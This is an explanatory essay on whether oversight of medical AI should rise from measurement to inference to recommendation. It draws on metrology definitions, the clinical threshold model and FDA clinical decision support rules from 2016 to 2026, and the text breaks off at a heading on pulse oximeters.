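# Should AI oversight depend on whether an output measures, infers or recommends?

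## Three kinds of output and the argument for overseeing them differently

An artificial intelligence (AI) system may measure a quantity, such as a heart rate. It may infer something that nobody has observed directly, such as a diagnosis or a 12% risk of stroke. It may also recommend an action, such as starting a drug. Many people find it natural to supervise the recommendation more strictly than the heart rate, and parts of medical device law and AI law tend to do the same. The *oversight burden* is everything that a law or an institution demands before and during use (testing, outside approval, documentation, human review, monitoring). The question is whether this burden should rise from measurement to inference to recommendation.

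Mara, an invented patient, has diabetes. A glucose sensor under her skin sends its signal to a phone app and to a pump that delivers insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. At 3 p.m. the app shows a reading of 4.6 mmol/L (millimoles per litre). This reading is a *measurement*, an output that assigns a value to a quantity and that someone can check against a reference, within a stated uncertainty.

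Under the reading, the app gives a 30% chance that Mara's glucose will fall below 3.9 mmol/L within half an hour. Doctors commonly draw the line for low blood glucose there. A mild low brings shaking and sweating, and a deep one can bring unconsciousness. The 30% is an *inference*, an output that states something uncertain and not directly observed. Because it concerns something that has not yet happened, it is also a *prediction*. A diagnosis is an inference without being a prediction. (The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses both words more widely.)

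The app then advises Mara to eat 15 g of carbohydrate. This is a *recommendation*, a proposed action that a person may accept or refuse. Finally, the pump stops the insulin by itself. This is a *decision*, a choice that takes effect, whether a person or a system makes it. Mara also makes a decision if she reads the advice and eats nothing.

### What makes a reading a measurement

The standard definitions come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), through which eight international organisations agree on the language of metrology, the science of measurement. The third edition of its *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM3, 2008) defines a quantity as a property with a magnitude that one can express as a number and a reference. The reference is often a unit, but it can also be a procedure or a reference material. One of its examples is the sodium concentration in a given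 person's blood plasma at a given time, 143 mmol/l. Mara's 4.6 mmol/L has the same form.

The JCGM's VIM3 defines *measurement* as the process of obtaining by experiment one or more values that can reasonably be attributed to a quantity. Measurement presupposes a procedure and a calibrated measuring system. In 2013 the committee added a note that "by experiment" also covers models and calculations based on theory. Software that calculates the displayed value from a sensor's signal therefore does not turn a measurement into an inference, which matters for the many medical sensors that display estimates.

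A measurement needs an honest account of its error. The JCGM's VIM3 entry *measurement uncertainty* describes uncertainty as a number, such as a standard deviation, for the spread of values that one might attribute to the quantity, given the information at hand. Suppose Mara's reading of 4.6 mmol/L has a standard uncertainty of 0.3 mmol/L and normally distributed errors. Then 3.9 is 2.3 standard deviations below her reading, and there is about a 1% chance that her glucose is already below 3.9. The JCGM's VIM3 entry *measurement result* allows the whole result to be a probability distribution, so including a probability doesn't make an output an inference.

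The 1% and the 30% would look alike on a screen. The 1% describes doubt about a concentration that exists now, and a laboratory could remove most of that doubt by testing a blood sample taken at three o'clock. The test couldn't do the same for the 30%, which concerns a future event that depends on what Mara does next.

Metrologists disagree about how to describe the doubt in a measurement. One proposal for the fourth edition of the VIM defined uncertainty as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". The JCGM's VIM3 defines the *measurand* as the quantity that one intends to measure. According to the minutes of the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), about 450 people gave their opinion at a webinar in July 2025. Two thirds favoured the new wording and half also wanted more justification for it, but the drafters kept the older statistical definition. The proposed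 wording would have made a measurement look more like an inference, because it treats the result as a belief about which some doubt remains.

A reading also needs a link to the reference. The JCGM's VIM3 entry *metrological traceability* requires a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which contributes to the uncertainty. For Mara's sensor, the chain might run from the factory to a laboratory analyser, and from the analyser to a reference material with a certified glucose content. The committee warns that traceability does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose or that no mistakes were made. An error of 0.3 mmol/L may be harmless when Mara is deciding whether to eat a biscuit, but serious when a pump acts on the reading while she sleeps. So even measurement, the bottom step of the ladder, requires someone to judge beforehand how accurate a reading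 must be for its intended use.

Diagnoses fall outside the VIM's definition of measurement, which does not apply to nominal properties. The JCGM's VIM3 entry *nominal property* covers properties without magnitude, such as a person's sex or the order of amino acids in a polypeptide. "Has pneumonia" is also a nominal property. A draft of the fourth edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), went to a vote between April and July 2026. It keeps the definition of measurement but adds a chapter on the "examination" of nominal properties, including reference values, calibration, traceability and uncertainty. Under rules like these, the maker of an AI system that sorts skin photographs into benign and malignant could produce much the same documentation as the maker of a thermometer. The JCGM's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025. According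 to the JCGM, its conclusions included that uncertainty matters in AI classification and that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology.

Scores are harder to classify. Because a reference may be a procedure, the hardness of a steel sample on the Rockwell scale counts as a quantity, even though a prescribed test defines the scale. A company could similarly argue that its "low-glucose score" of 62 measures what the company's own procedure yields. That would be true, but the only thing measured would be the score. Users care whether someone with a 62 is likely to have low glucose, and that claim would still be an inference and need to be supported as one.

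### From a probability to a piece of advice

Mara cannot decide what to do from the 30% alone. In the 1970s two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out what a doctor needs besides a probability to justify treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their reasoning in terms of expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

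Two options (eat or do not eat) and two states of the world (a low is coming or it is not) give four outcomes. The table gives each outcome a value out of 100 for two people. Mara lives alone and no longer feels her lows coming. Tom, who uses the same device, notices his early and can treat them within minutes. He is also trying to lose weight, so a needless snack is worse for him than for her.

| Outcome | Value to Mara | Value to Tom |
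|---|---|---|
| Eats, and a low was coming (U1) | 98 | 94 |
| Eats, and no low was coming (U2) | 98 | 94 |
| Does not eat, and goes low (U3) | 80 | 85 |
| Does not eat, and stays above 3.9 (U4) | 100 | 100 |

Let p be the probability that a low is coming. Eating has the expected value p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2, and not eating has the expected value p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4. Write B for the benefit of acting when action is needed, which is U1 − U3, and H for the harm of acting needlessly, which is U4 − U2. Eating is then the better option when

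p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B).

For Mara, B is 18 and H is 2, so her threshold is 2/20, or 10%. For Tom, B is 9 and H is 6, so his is 6/15, or 40%. The forecast of 30% lies between the two, so Mara does better to eat (an expected value of 98 against 94) and Tom does better not to (95.5 against 94). Neither is mistaken about glucose. A sharper forecast would lead them to the same choice if it moved the probability below 10% or above 40%. Between those figures they should choose differently, however well founded the forecast is. If the app tells both of them to eat 15 g, its maker has replaced Tom's priorities with Mara's or someone else's.

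A recommendation combines a probability with a value judgement. It also contains estimates of what the action will do, which Djulbegovic and colleagues separate from the value judgement. Their threshold for treatment is the rate of harm from treatment times the weight the patient gives to that harm, divided by the product of the damage the disease does without treatment and the share of it that treatment prevents. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of the damage from a disease that seriously harms 25% of those who have it. A patient who minds a bleed exactly as much as the disease's damage should take the drug once the probability of disease exceeds 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.25), which is 10%. For a patient who finds a bleed three times as bad, the threshold is 30%. Trials can correct the 2%, the 80% and the 25%, but not the factor of three, which is the patient's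 value judgement.

Sinclair, Cook and colleagues express the values more plainly, as the number of patients one would be willing to treat to spare one of them the event. If that number is 20 and the treatment halves the risk, treatment makes sense above a risk of 1 / (20 × 0.5), or 10%. If it is 50, the minimum drops to 4%. Similarly, Mara's 10% threshold means she accepts nine needless snacks for every one that prevents a low.

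The formula fails when the measure of the stakes already includes the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the example of recurrent blood clots, where the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent. An analyst who uses the rate of new clots as both the probability of disease and the measure of damage counts it twice. They propose treating the underlying condition as certain and calculating a threshold for the risk of the event alone. The table above avoids double counting because its scores measure how bad a low is once it has happened, and only p represents the chance of one.

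*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds a third option to acting and waiting, which is to gather more information first. This gives two probability thresholds. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the higher one the doctor treats without testing, and in between the doctor tests. For Mara the test might be a finger-prick, which takes half a minute and a drop of blood. An app that goes straight from its forecast to "eat" may be giving poor advice even when its probability is right, because a better measurement was easily available.

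The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio of B to H that a threshold implies. Suppose the app gives no advice and only sounds an alarm when the predicted chance of a low passes 20%. As a signal to eat, that threshold suits only a person for whom B is four times H, even if the maker never considered the ratio. An alarm based on the reading alone also involves a choice of this kind. If the maker raises its threshold from 4.0 to 4.5 mmol/L, users will get more false alarms and miss fewer lows, and the maker will have made that trade-off for them. An output that looks like a measurement or a prediction can therefore still contain the part of a recommendation that evidence cannot check.

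The implied ratio is only weak evidence of what the person who set the cut-off was thinking. It follows only if that person was maximising expected utility, and Djulbegovic and colleagues note that people often violate expected utility theory. They add that clinicians have made little use of the threshold model because its thresholds have typically seemed implausibly far from those that doctors apply in practice. The formula poorly describes how people arrive at a recommendation, but it is a guide to what a recommendation must contain to be consistent.

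### The four stages of automation

The idea of sorting machine functions along such a ladder predates current AI and comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The sensor, forecast, advice and pump in Mara's device correspond to these stages in order.

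The forecast adds a claim about something unobserved to the reading, and the advice adds values to the forecast. When the pump stops the insulin, it adds nothing new to the reasoning, but the choice now takes effect without Mara's involvement.

How much the system does without Mara is a separate matter from which stage it automates. Within each stage, Parasuraman and colleagues allow automation at any level from low to high, and one system can combine different levels at different stages. The pump might stop only after Mara presses "yes", stop unless she objects within a minute, or stop at once and notify her afterwards. All three versions automate the same stage but leave her with very different amounts of control. A ladder of output types records the stage but not the level of automation.

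The three researchers also did not think that the stage settles how much to automate. They proposed judging a design first by its effects on human performance, then by its reliability and the consequences of its actions when they go wrong. They were also classifying functions for engineers, whereas a regulator who goes by output classifies what the machine produces. For example, a sealed pump with no screen would perform all four functions, but its user would see only the last.

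Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, makes a similar distinction but uses it differently. For organisations that use language models in high-stakes settings, Dixon distinguishes three outputs: probabilistic evidence, a candidate recommendation, and a report of the system's own confidence. Dixon argues that organisations should not merge these into one measure of trust, and that the system's stated confidence should not be the main factor in deciding how far to rely on the system. The organisation then acts on a weighted average of the system's recommendation and an independently validated one. If the app proposes 15 g of carbohydrate, Mara's clinic has a standing plan of 5 g, and the weight on the app is one half, she eats 10 g.

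The weight depends on the risk and the evidence about the system's reliability. Dixon tested the scheme on simulations and a replay of historical market data, which are quite different from treating a patient with a pump. Still, the scheme offers an alternative in which two recommendations can deserve quite different supervision because one has the better record.

### The argument for graded oversight

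The case for a burden that rises with the kind of output rests on three premises:

1. People can check a measurement case by case, a probability only over many cases, and a recommendation only once they agree on values.
2. Each step takes more of the judgement away from the person and gives it to the system.
3. Oversight should track both: the harder an output is to check, and the more judgement the system takes over, the more a law or an institution should demand.

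If all three hold, the burden should, other things being equal, be heaviest for recommendations, lighter for predictions and lightest for measurements.

Mara's device illustrates the first premise. If a laboratory test at three o'clock returns 4.4 mmol/L, she knows that the device's reading was off by 0.2. No single test can check the 30% forecast this way, because a good forecast is compatible with her going low by half past three or not. Ten such forecasts hardly help, since three lows are expected but five or more will occur about 15% of the time even if the 30% is exactly right. Over a thousand separate forecasts, about 300 lows are expected, and 450 would be strong evidence that 30% was too low. Only somebody with records from many users can run that check quickly, which is a reason for putting the duty on the maker or a regulator. Passing the check is not enough, because an app that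 showed everyone 30% all day would pass among people who go low 30% of the time but be useless to each of them.

Advice is even harder to check, partly because people who follow it cannot see what would have happened otherwise. If Mara eats and stays above 3.9 for the next half-hour, she cannot tell whether the snack prevented a low or was unnecessary, or whether the forecast was right. A trial that compares many users with and without the advice can show how many lows it prevented and how many needless snacks it caused. Mara and Tom will still disagree about whether preventing those lows was worth the extra snacks, because that depends on their values.

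Several kinds of evidence would count against this premise. Some measurements might fail in ways their users cannot notice, such as readings from a sensor whose error depends on who wears it. Some predictions might come true or false so quickly and so often that checking them takes almost no effort. And for some recommendations, the relevant values may hardly differ from person to person, so checking them would be no harder than running an ordinary trial.

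The second premise concerns what is left for the person to do. Given a reading of 4.6 mmol/L, Mara must work out where her glucose is heading and whether to care. The forecast does the first part for her, the advice does both, and the pump can leave her with only a notification. Whether people actually keep the judgement that an output formally leaves them is an empirical question. Evidence against the premise would include experiments in which people followed a bare probability as readily as explicit advice, institutions in which staff treat a score as final, and findings that people examine a suggestion more critically when it is openly labelled as one. The danger is *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion because a machine made it, and the premise holds only if that tendency grows from one step to the next.

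The third premise is a claim about what ought to happen, so evidence bears on it less directly. It would be much weaker if recorded harm were more closely related to other factors, such as how severe and how reversible an error is, how many people it reaches, or how much time anyone has to step in. These factors usually differ between cases, and a wrong reading that drives a pump overnight can do more damage than wrong advice about a biscuit. Errors in a measurement also carry through to the outputs based on it. If Mara's glucose is really 3.7 and the sensor gives 4.6, the forecast, the advice and the pump all start from the wrong number, and a reviewer who looks only at the advice will find nothing wrong.

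Evidence that the added oversight does not catch errors, or that makers avoid it by relabeling their products, would also weaken the premise. The maker of the alarm at 20%, for example, could delete only the words "eat 15 g", keep the cut-off, and sell the product as a prediction.

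## US law on software that supports doctors' decisions

In the United States, medical software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing, treating, curing or mitigating a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker must show the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For the highest-risk class, the maker must win approval with evidence about the product itself. Software outside the definition faces none of these requirements, so the largest difference in oversight is between software that meets the definition and software that doesn't.

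Under US law, a program that calculates a potassium level from a blood sample is a medical device, but one that reads a patient's record and ranks treatments for glaucoma may not be. The legal boundary between devices and other software therefore does not follow the progression from measurement to recommendation.

### The four criteria

Congress drew this line in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section takes some *clinical decision support*, software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care, out of the definition of a device. A software function escapes only if it meets all four criteria:

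1. Input: the maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system", such as the leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG).
2. Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as studies and guidelines.
3. Recommendation: it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
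4. Review: it enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

In the statute, "recommendations" has a broader meaning than in the ladder of measuring, inferring and recommending. A recommendation about diagnosis can be an inference, such as that the patient probably has pneumonia. The same criterion therefore covers both inferences and proposed actions. The input criterion catches most measurements, regardless of what the software advises.

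Congress also kept two exceptions for serious risk. The exclusion does not cover software that meets the legal test for the highest-risk class of device. After public notice and comment, the health secretary can also bring a function back under device law by finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Both exceptions depend on how much harm the software could do, whatever kind of output it produces.

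The FDA explains how it reads the four criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes only a minor correction to the version of 6 January, which replaced guidance from 2022. The guidance is not binding. Its many examples indicate what the FDA intends to enforce, but a court could read the statute differently.

### Why the input matters so much

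In the FDA's view, software fails the input criterion if it interprets the clinical meaning of a signal, a pattern or an image. The agency's examples include measuring a structure on a scan, detecting a heart rate from an ECG waveform, and determining a potassium level from the electrochemical response of a laboratory test. All three are plain measurements. Once the laboratory has entered "4.0 mmol/L" in the patient's record, however, the potassium level counts as medical information, and a second program can use it to advise a doctor without being a device. The FDA therefore regulates the software that produced the number but might not regulate the software that recommends what to do about it.

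The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but it treats a continuous monitor's readings as a *pattern*, meaning multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. Software may take laboratory glucose results and a diagnosis of pre-diabetes from the record and offer the doctor a list of next steps, such as more frequent visits or a referral. That software is not a device if the doctor can review the basis of the list. Software that checks a monitor's output every 30 minutes for possible lows and notifies the doctor is a device. Mara's forecast would also be a device, even if it went only to her doctor.

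The FDA concedes that there is a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling, and it gives no number at which repeated measurements become a pattern. Its examples suggest a border somewhere between hourly and daily. It counts glucose readings every half-hour and hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen as patterns, but not daily results of a basic blood panel or a patient's average number of steps per day. However, it also counts a series of tests over 24 hours for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, even though each test is a discrete laboratory result much like those in the daily panel.

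The FDA draws the same line in radiology. One of its examples is a program that uses a radiologist's findings to draft a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A health professional then reviews and finalises the draft. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against this program, but it does if the program also analyses the image to generate the findings or make measurements. Both versions might produce the same diagnosis, but in the first, a radiologist has already recorded findings from the image and can notice when the draft departs from them.

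The table sets some of the FDA's examples against the ladder. All of them concern software for health professionals.

| What the software does | Kind of output | Status in the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Determines a potassium level from an electrochemical signal | Measurement | Device |
| Detects heart rate from an ECG waveform | Measurement | Device |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Prediction | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
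| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Prediction | Device |
| Ranks treatments for glaucoma, using the diagnosis in the record | Recommendation | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Names one antibiotic, using symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Recommendation | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Indicates whether to start a particular drug after a suspected stroke, using the radiologist's score | Recommendation | Device |

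Predictions and recommendations each appear with more than one status, so the kind of output cannot determine their status. The measurements all have the strictest status.

### Risk scores and single answers since 2022

The middle status in the table is new. Under the 2022 guidance, the FDA would have regulated both the cardiovascular prediction and the single antibiotic. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the two passages responsible. The first treated "a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" as a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output, so the software failed the recommendation criterion. The second classified software as a device if it offered a single output instead of a list of options. The FDA could therefore regulate software that gave only a 12% risk of stroke more heavily than software that listed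 treatments for stroke, although a list of treatments is closer to an action.

In January 2026 the FDA deleted both passages. It kept the general rule that software fails the recommendation criterion if it provides a specific output or directive. But it added that it will exercise *enforcement discretion*, meaning it does not intend to enforce the requirements of device law, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Besides the cardiovascular prediction and the antibiotic, its examples include an estimate of the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, and a program that assigns people with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway.

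Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the criterion, so it is legally a device. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute, which uses the plural "recommendations", a word the 2022 guidance had apparently given considerable weight. If the agency had decided that one recommendation is enough, the software would no longer have met the definition of a device, and the FDA would have needed a new reading of the law or a formal order from the health secretary to regulate it as one again. Enforcement discretion is easier to reverse. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA can withdraw it, but they find it unclear why the agency chose this route when developers get the same result either way. Some accounts blur the difference between enforcement discretion and non-device status. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from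 the law firm Cooley, describes software with a single recommendation as potentially "non-device", which is more than the FDA has granted.

*The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, explains that software still fails the condition if it offers one recommendation when other appropriate ones exist. The FDA continues to expect software to list all appropriate options, but accepts that there is sometimes only one. Neither Hardian Health nor Covington could find a definition of when only one option is clinically appropriate.

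On one possible reading, based on the threshold model, only one option is appropriate if the probability lies beyond every reasonable patient's threshold. A 60% chance of a low is above both Mara's threshold and Tom's, so software that names one option takes no choice from either of them. At 30%, which is between their thresholds, naming one option makes a value judgement for the patient. On this reading, the FDA's condition identifies cases where the value judgement doesn't affect the choice and evidence can settle the remaining claims, which would be a good reason for lighter oversight.

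The FDA's examples fit this reading only in part. Often one antibiotic is the sensible choice, but whether someone with chronic back pain should see a surgical specialist or continue conservative care depends partly on how that person weighs pain against the risks of an operation. The cardiovascular prediction fits worst, because a probability is not an option. A doctor who learns that a patient's risk is 12% still has to compare it with a threshold. The FDA treats an inference as advice when it lists this prediction among software with "only one recommendation".

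Critics fault the FDA both for regulating too much of this software and for regulating too little. The Senate HELP Committee argues in *Patients and Families First* that the 2022 guidance conflicted with the Cures Act, because Congress had explicitly excluded many of these tools from the definition of a device. The committee expects FDA review to slow digital health, and even after the January revision it tells the agency to stay within the Act. Senator Bill Cassidy had made a similar complaint in April 2024, according to the insurer Medmarc in *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software, but they also worry about the new policy. The agency issued it without asking for public comment, and they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly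 validated them.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency's reason for the recommendation criterion is that exempt software should inform a professional's judgement, not replace or direct it. That reason supports listing options when there are several, but gives little support to a list that the maker has padded to reach two, so the critics of 2022 had a point about single answers. Risk scores are a harder case, because a doctor cannot check a probability on one patient. The FDA recommends that makers describe their validation studies to users, but under enforcement discretion no regulator examines those studies before the product goes on sale.

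A bill in Congress would write part of the new policy into law. Representative Balderson's draft of the *Digital Health Screeners Act of 2026*, dated 7 April, would insert the words "a recommendation (where only one option is clinically appropriate) or" into the statute. Software that met the condition would no longer be a device, and the FDA could not change that by revising its guidance. The draft does not define the condition or mention risk scores, so the status of a bare probability would depend on whether it counts as "a recommendation". The draft would leave the input criterion unchanged.

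A House health subcommittee considered the bill on 15 April. René Quashie, a vice-president of the Consumer Technology Association, told the subcommittee that the bill addressed "a real and growing gap" (*Testimony of René Quashie*, 2026). The House Energy and Commerce Democrats still listed the bill without a number for that hearing.

### Time pressure, review and the patient as user

The two cardiovascular predictions in the table use the same inputs and produce the same kind of output. The only difference is that one concerns the next 24 hours. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the recommendation. It adds that urgency makes automation bias worse.

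Other pairs follow the same pattern. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that sorts chronic back pain, but it does regulate such software if the pain comes from an injury that may need immediate treatment. It also does not intend to regulate software that estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant, which helps doctors and patients plan. It does regulate software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during the surgery or hospital stay and guides immediate escalation of care. The patient's life is at stake in both transplant examples, so severity cannot explain why the FDA handles them differently. They differ mainly in how long the doctor has to think.

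This puts the burden in a different place from the argument for graded oversight, under which outputs that are harder to check need more supervision. A forecast for the next 24 hours is the easiest kind to score, because the hospital knows the next day who had a heart attack, while a ten-year risk takes ten years to test. But the FDA is concerned with checking before anyone acts, and a forecast that is easy to score afterwards may be impossible to question in time. For a patient in the emergency department, it matters more that the forecast can be questioned in time, but later scoring matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to know whether a product works.

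Commentators object to how the FDA has drawn this line. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that nobody can tell which time frames between "the next 24 hours" and an unspecified future require review. Covington notes that the FDA did not define "time-critical" in 2022 or 2026. It adds that, after complaints that the statute contains no time limit, the agency moved its limit from the recommendation criterion to the review criterion but did not change the overall policy.

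Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their practice, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one paper, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, before smartphones were common. One old paper is thin support for a claim about how doctors behave, and later experiments on automation bias are a better guide. But the objection doesn't affect the FDA's simpler argument that a doctor with ten minutes to decide on a stroke drug cannot read a validation study. Urgent software regulated as a device can still be sold, but somebody examines the evidence beforehand, when there is time.

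The review criterion can also separate two products that are otherwise almost identical. In one of the FDA's examples, software uses a cancer patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies and rank the approved chemotherapy drugs. In another, software does the same for depression treatments. Only the depression software is a device, because its maker leaves out the full study reports, the drugs' warnings and any indication of which studies best match the patient. The maker of the cancer software provides all three.

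A third example is an algorithm that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports summary performance. The FDA still calls it a device, because the doctor cannot see which information from the record it uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation for a particular patient.

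A maker can therefore take its software out of device regulation by adding documentation, without changing the advice the software gives. Doctors may not read that documentation. The statutory test is what the maker intends the software to enable, and the FDA says only that developers may need usability tests "in some cases". According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the disclosures that the FDA seemed to want in 2022 were virtually impossible to provide. In the 2026 text, the FDA accepts a summary of the general approach and warns against information overload. Busy doctors are more likely to read a short summary, but it gives them less detail to question.

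The last test is who uses the software. Congress exempted only recommendations to health professionals, and the FDA states that software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples, close to Mara's situation, is software that calculates an insulin dose from a patient's food, glucose level before the meal and expected exercise. It fails the recommendation criterion because the user is not a professional, and the review criterion because the decision is urgent. The advice for Mara to eat 15 g would fail for both reasons, and also because it relies on a continuous sensor.

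Under separate policies, the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient software, even though the software is legally a device. But Covington points out that drafts of the decision support guidance proposed enforcement discretion for certain consumer tools, and that neither the 2022 nor the 2026 version included it.

A doctor is usually better placed than a patient to notice that a probability looks wrong or that a study does not apply, which is a sound reason to distinguish between them. But the patient may know more about other parts of a recommendation. Mara knows better than her doctor how much she minds a needless snack and whether she can still feel a low coming. The US rule protects patients from errors of inference that they cannot detect. It protects them less when a doctor's software applies someone else's values, because the doctor the law trusts to catch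 mistakes may not know the patient's priorities either.

### Should measurement carry the heavier rule?

There is a good argument for regulating the potassium reading more strictly than the advice. A doctor can compare "consider drug X" with the guidelines and with what the patient has said, and can reject it. But the doctor cannot recalculate "potassium 4.0 mmol/L" from the electrochemical response, and if the system is faulty, repeating the test on it may only repeat the error. Checking the advice will not expose a wrong reading either, as in the case of Mara's sensor.

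Testing before sale also suits measurements particularly well, because every later user benefits from the maker's comparison with a reference. The argument for graded oversight included the claim that measurements are easy to check. That is true for someone with a laboratory, but measurements can be the hardest output for a doctor at the bedside to check. US law uses the doctor's ability to check as its standard.

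History explains at least as much of the rule. The FDA says that products that use images and signals "have been regulated as devices for many years". The Senate HELP Committee reports that developers and users of decision support software had historically had no regulatory dealings with the agency, and that health care providers build many of the tools in-house. In 2016 Congress largely kept the existing treatment of both groups. A rule with historical origins can still be sensible, but if this one is, it should match what doctors can and cannot check.

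US law only roughly matches regulation to how hard an output is for a doctor to check. The FDA classes as a device any software that reads five successive intervals between heartbeats from a patient's record, notices a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up testing, even though a doctor could compare the five numbers by eye. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs from a database of clinical studies is not classed as a device if its documentation is good enough, though reproducing the ranking might take days. The criterion based on inputs also covers far more than measurements. Software that distinguishes two kinds of stroke on a scan is making an inference, and software that plans radiotherapy from a scan is recommending a treatment. Like a potassium reading, both are close to a raw signal. Under its wellness policy, however, the FDA leaves many sensors alone if their makers avoid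 medical claims.

The heavier rule is therefore defensible for raw signals that no clinician can interpret unaided, but hard to defend for short series of numbers that any clinician can read. Congress could have let the review criterion decide the simple cases, since it addresses the doctor's ability to check more directly. The lighter rule for advice needs a separate defence, which depends on doctors actually questioning what the software tells them. Strict testing of the potassium reading does not make them do that.

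### The FDA's 2026 proposal for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA put forward a scheme much closer to the ladder. The scheme appears in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about devices built on models that generate text or other content. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes.

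The FDA proposes to rate each software function on two axes, which Lenz (2026) describes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The first is the function's level of activity: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a professional's supervision, or fully autonomous. The second is the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. Lenz compares these axes to the probability and severity of harm, which device makers already use to assess risk. The reasoning is that errors are more likely to cause harm as human oversight decreases.

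Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, gives the FDA's examples. A cardiovascular risk score is non-directive and belongs at the lowest level of activity, although four years earlier the agency had called such scores specific outputs and regulated them as devices. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low overall, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. The two axes can separate outputs of the same kind, which the ladder cannot do. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive. The agency also suggests that functions for patients may rank higher, because patients cannot check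 the output.

The grid would not replace the four criteria. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington notes that the FDA does not say which functions are devices or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes. If the FDA adopted the grid unchanged, measurement would still strongly affect whether a product is a device, and directiveness would help determine how much evidence a device's maker must supply.

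The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but argues that the line between non-directive and action-directing output "is not self-evident" and needs objective criteria with worked examples. The Chamber wants the FDA to apply section 520(o) before the grid, and not to presume that software for patients is riskier. It distinguishes a tool that collects points to raise at a future appointment from one that recommends changing a medication at once. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design products around the categories instead of the risk. The Chamber speaks for companies that would bear the cost of stricter rules, but the FDA's own pair of cancer and depression tools illustrates that a small difference can already have large consequences.

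The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society in *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has since made draft guidance on generative AI one of its top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

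## Readings that rest on estimation: oxygen, blood pressure and blood flow

An oxygen saturation of 94% in a patient's record is the output of a model that engineers fitted to other people's blood. Doctors usually take the number as fact and reserve their doubts for what software recommends based on it. If measurements already contain inferences of this kind, lighter oversight of them needs a justification other than that they are not inferences.

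Three devices are test cases for the distinction between measuring and inferring. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from light, a wristband estimates blood pressure from the shape of a pulse, and a computer program estimates a pressure ratio from a heart scan without measuring any pressure in the heart's arteries. Each relies more on estimation than the one before.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

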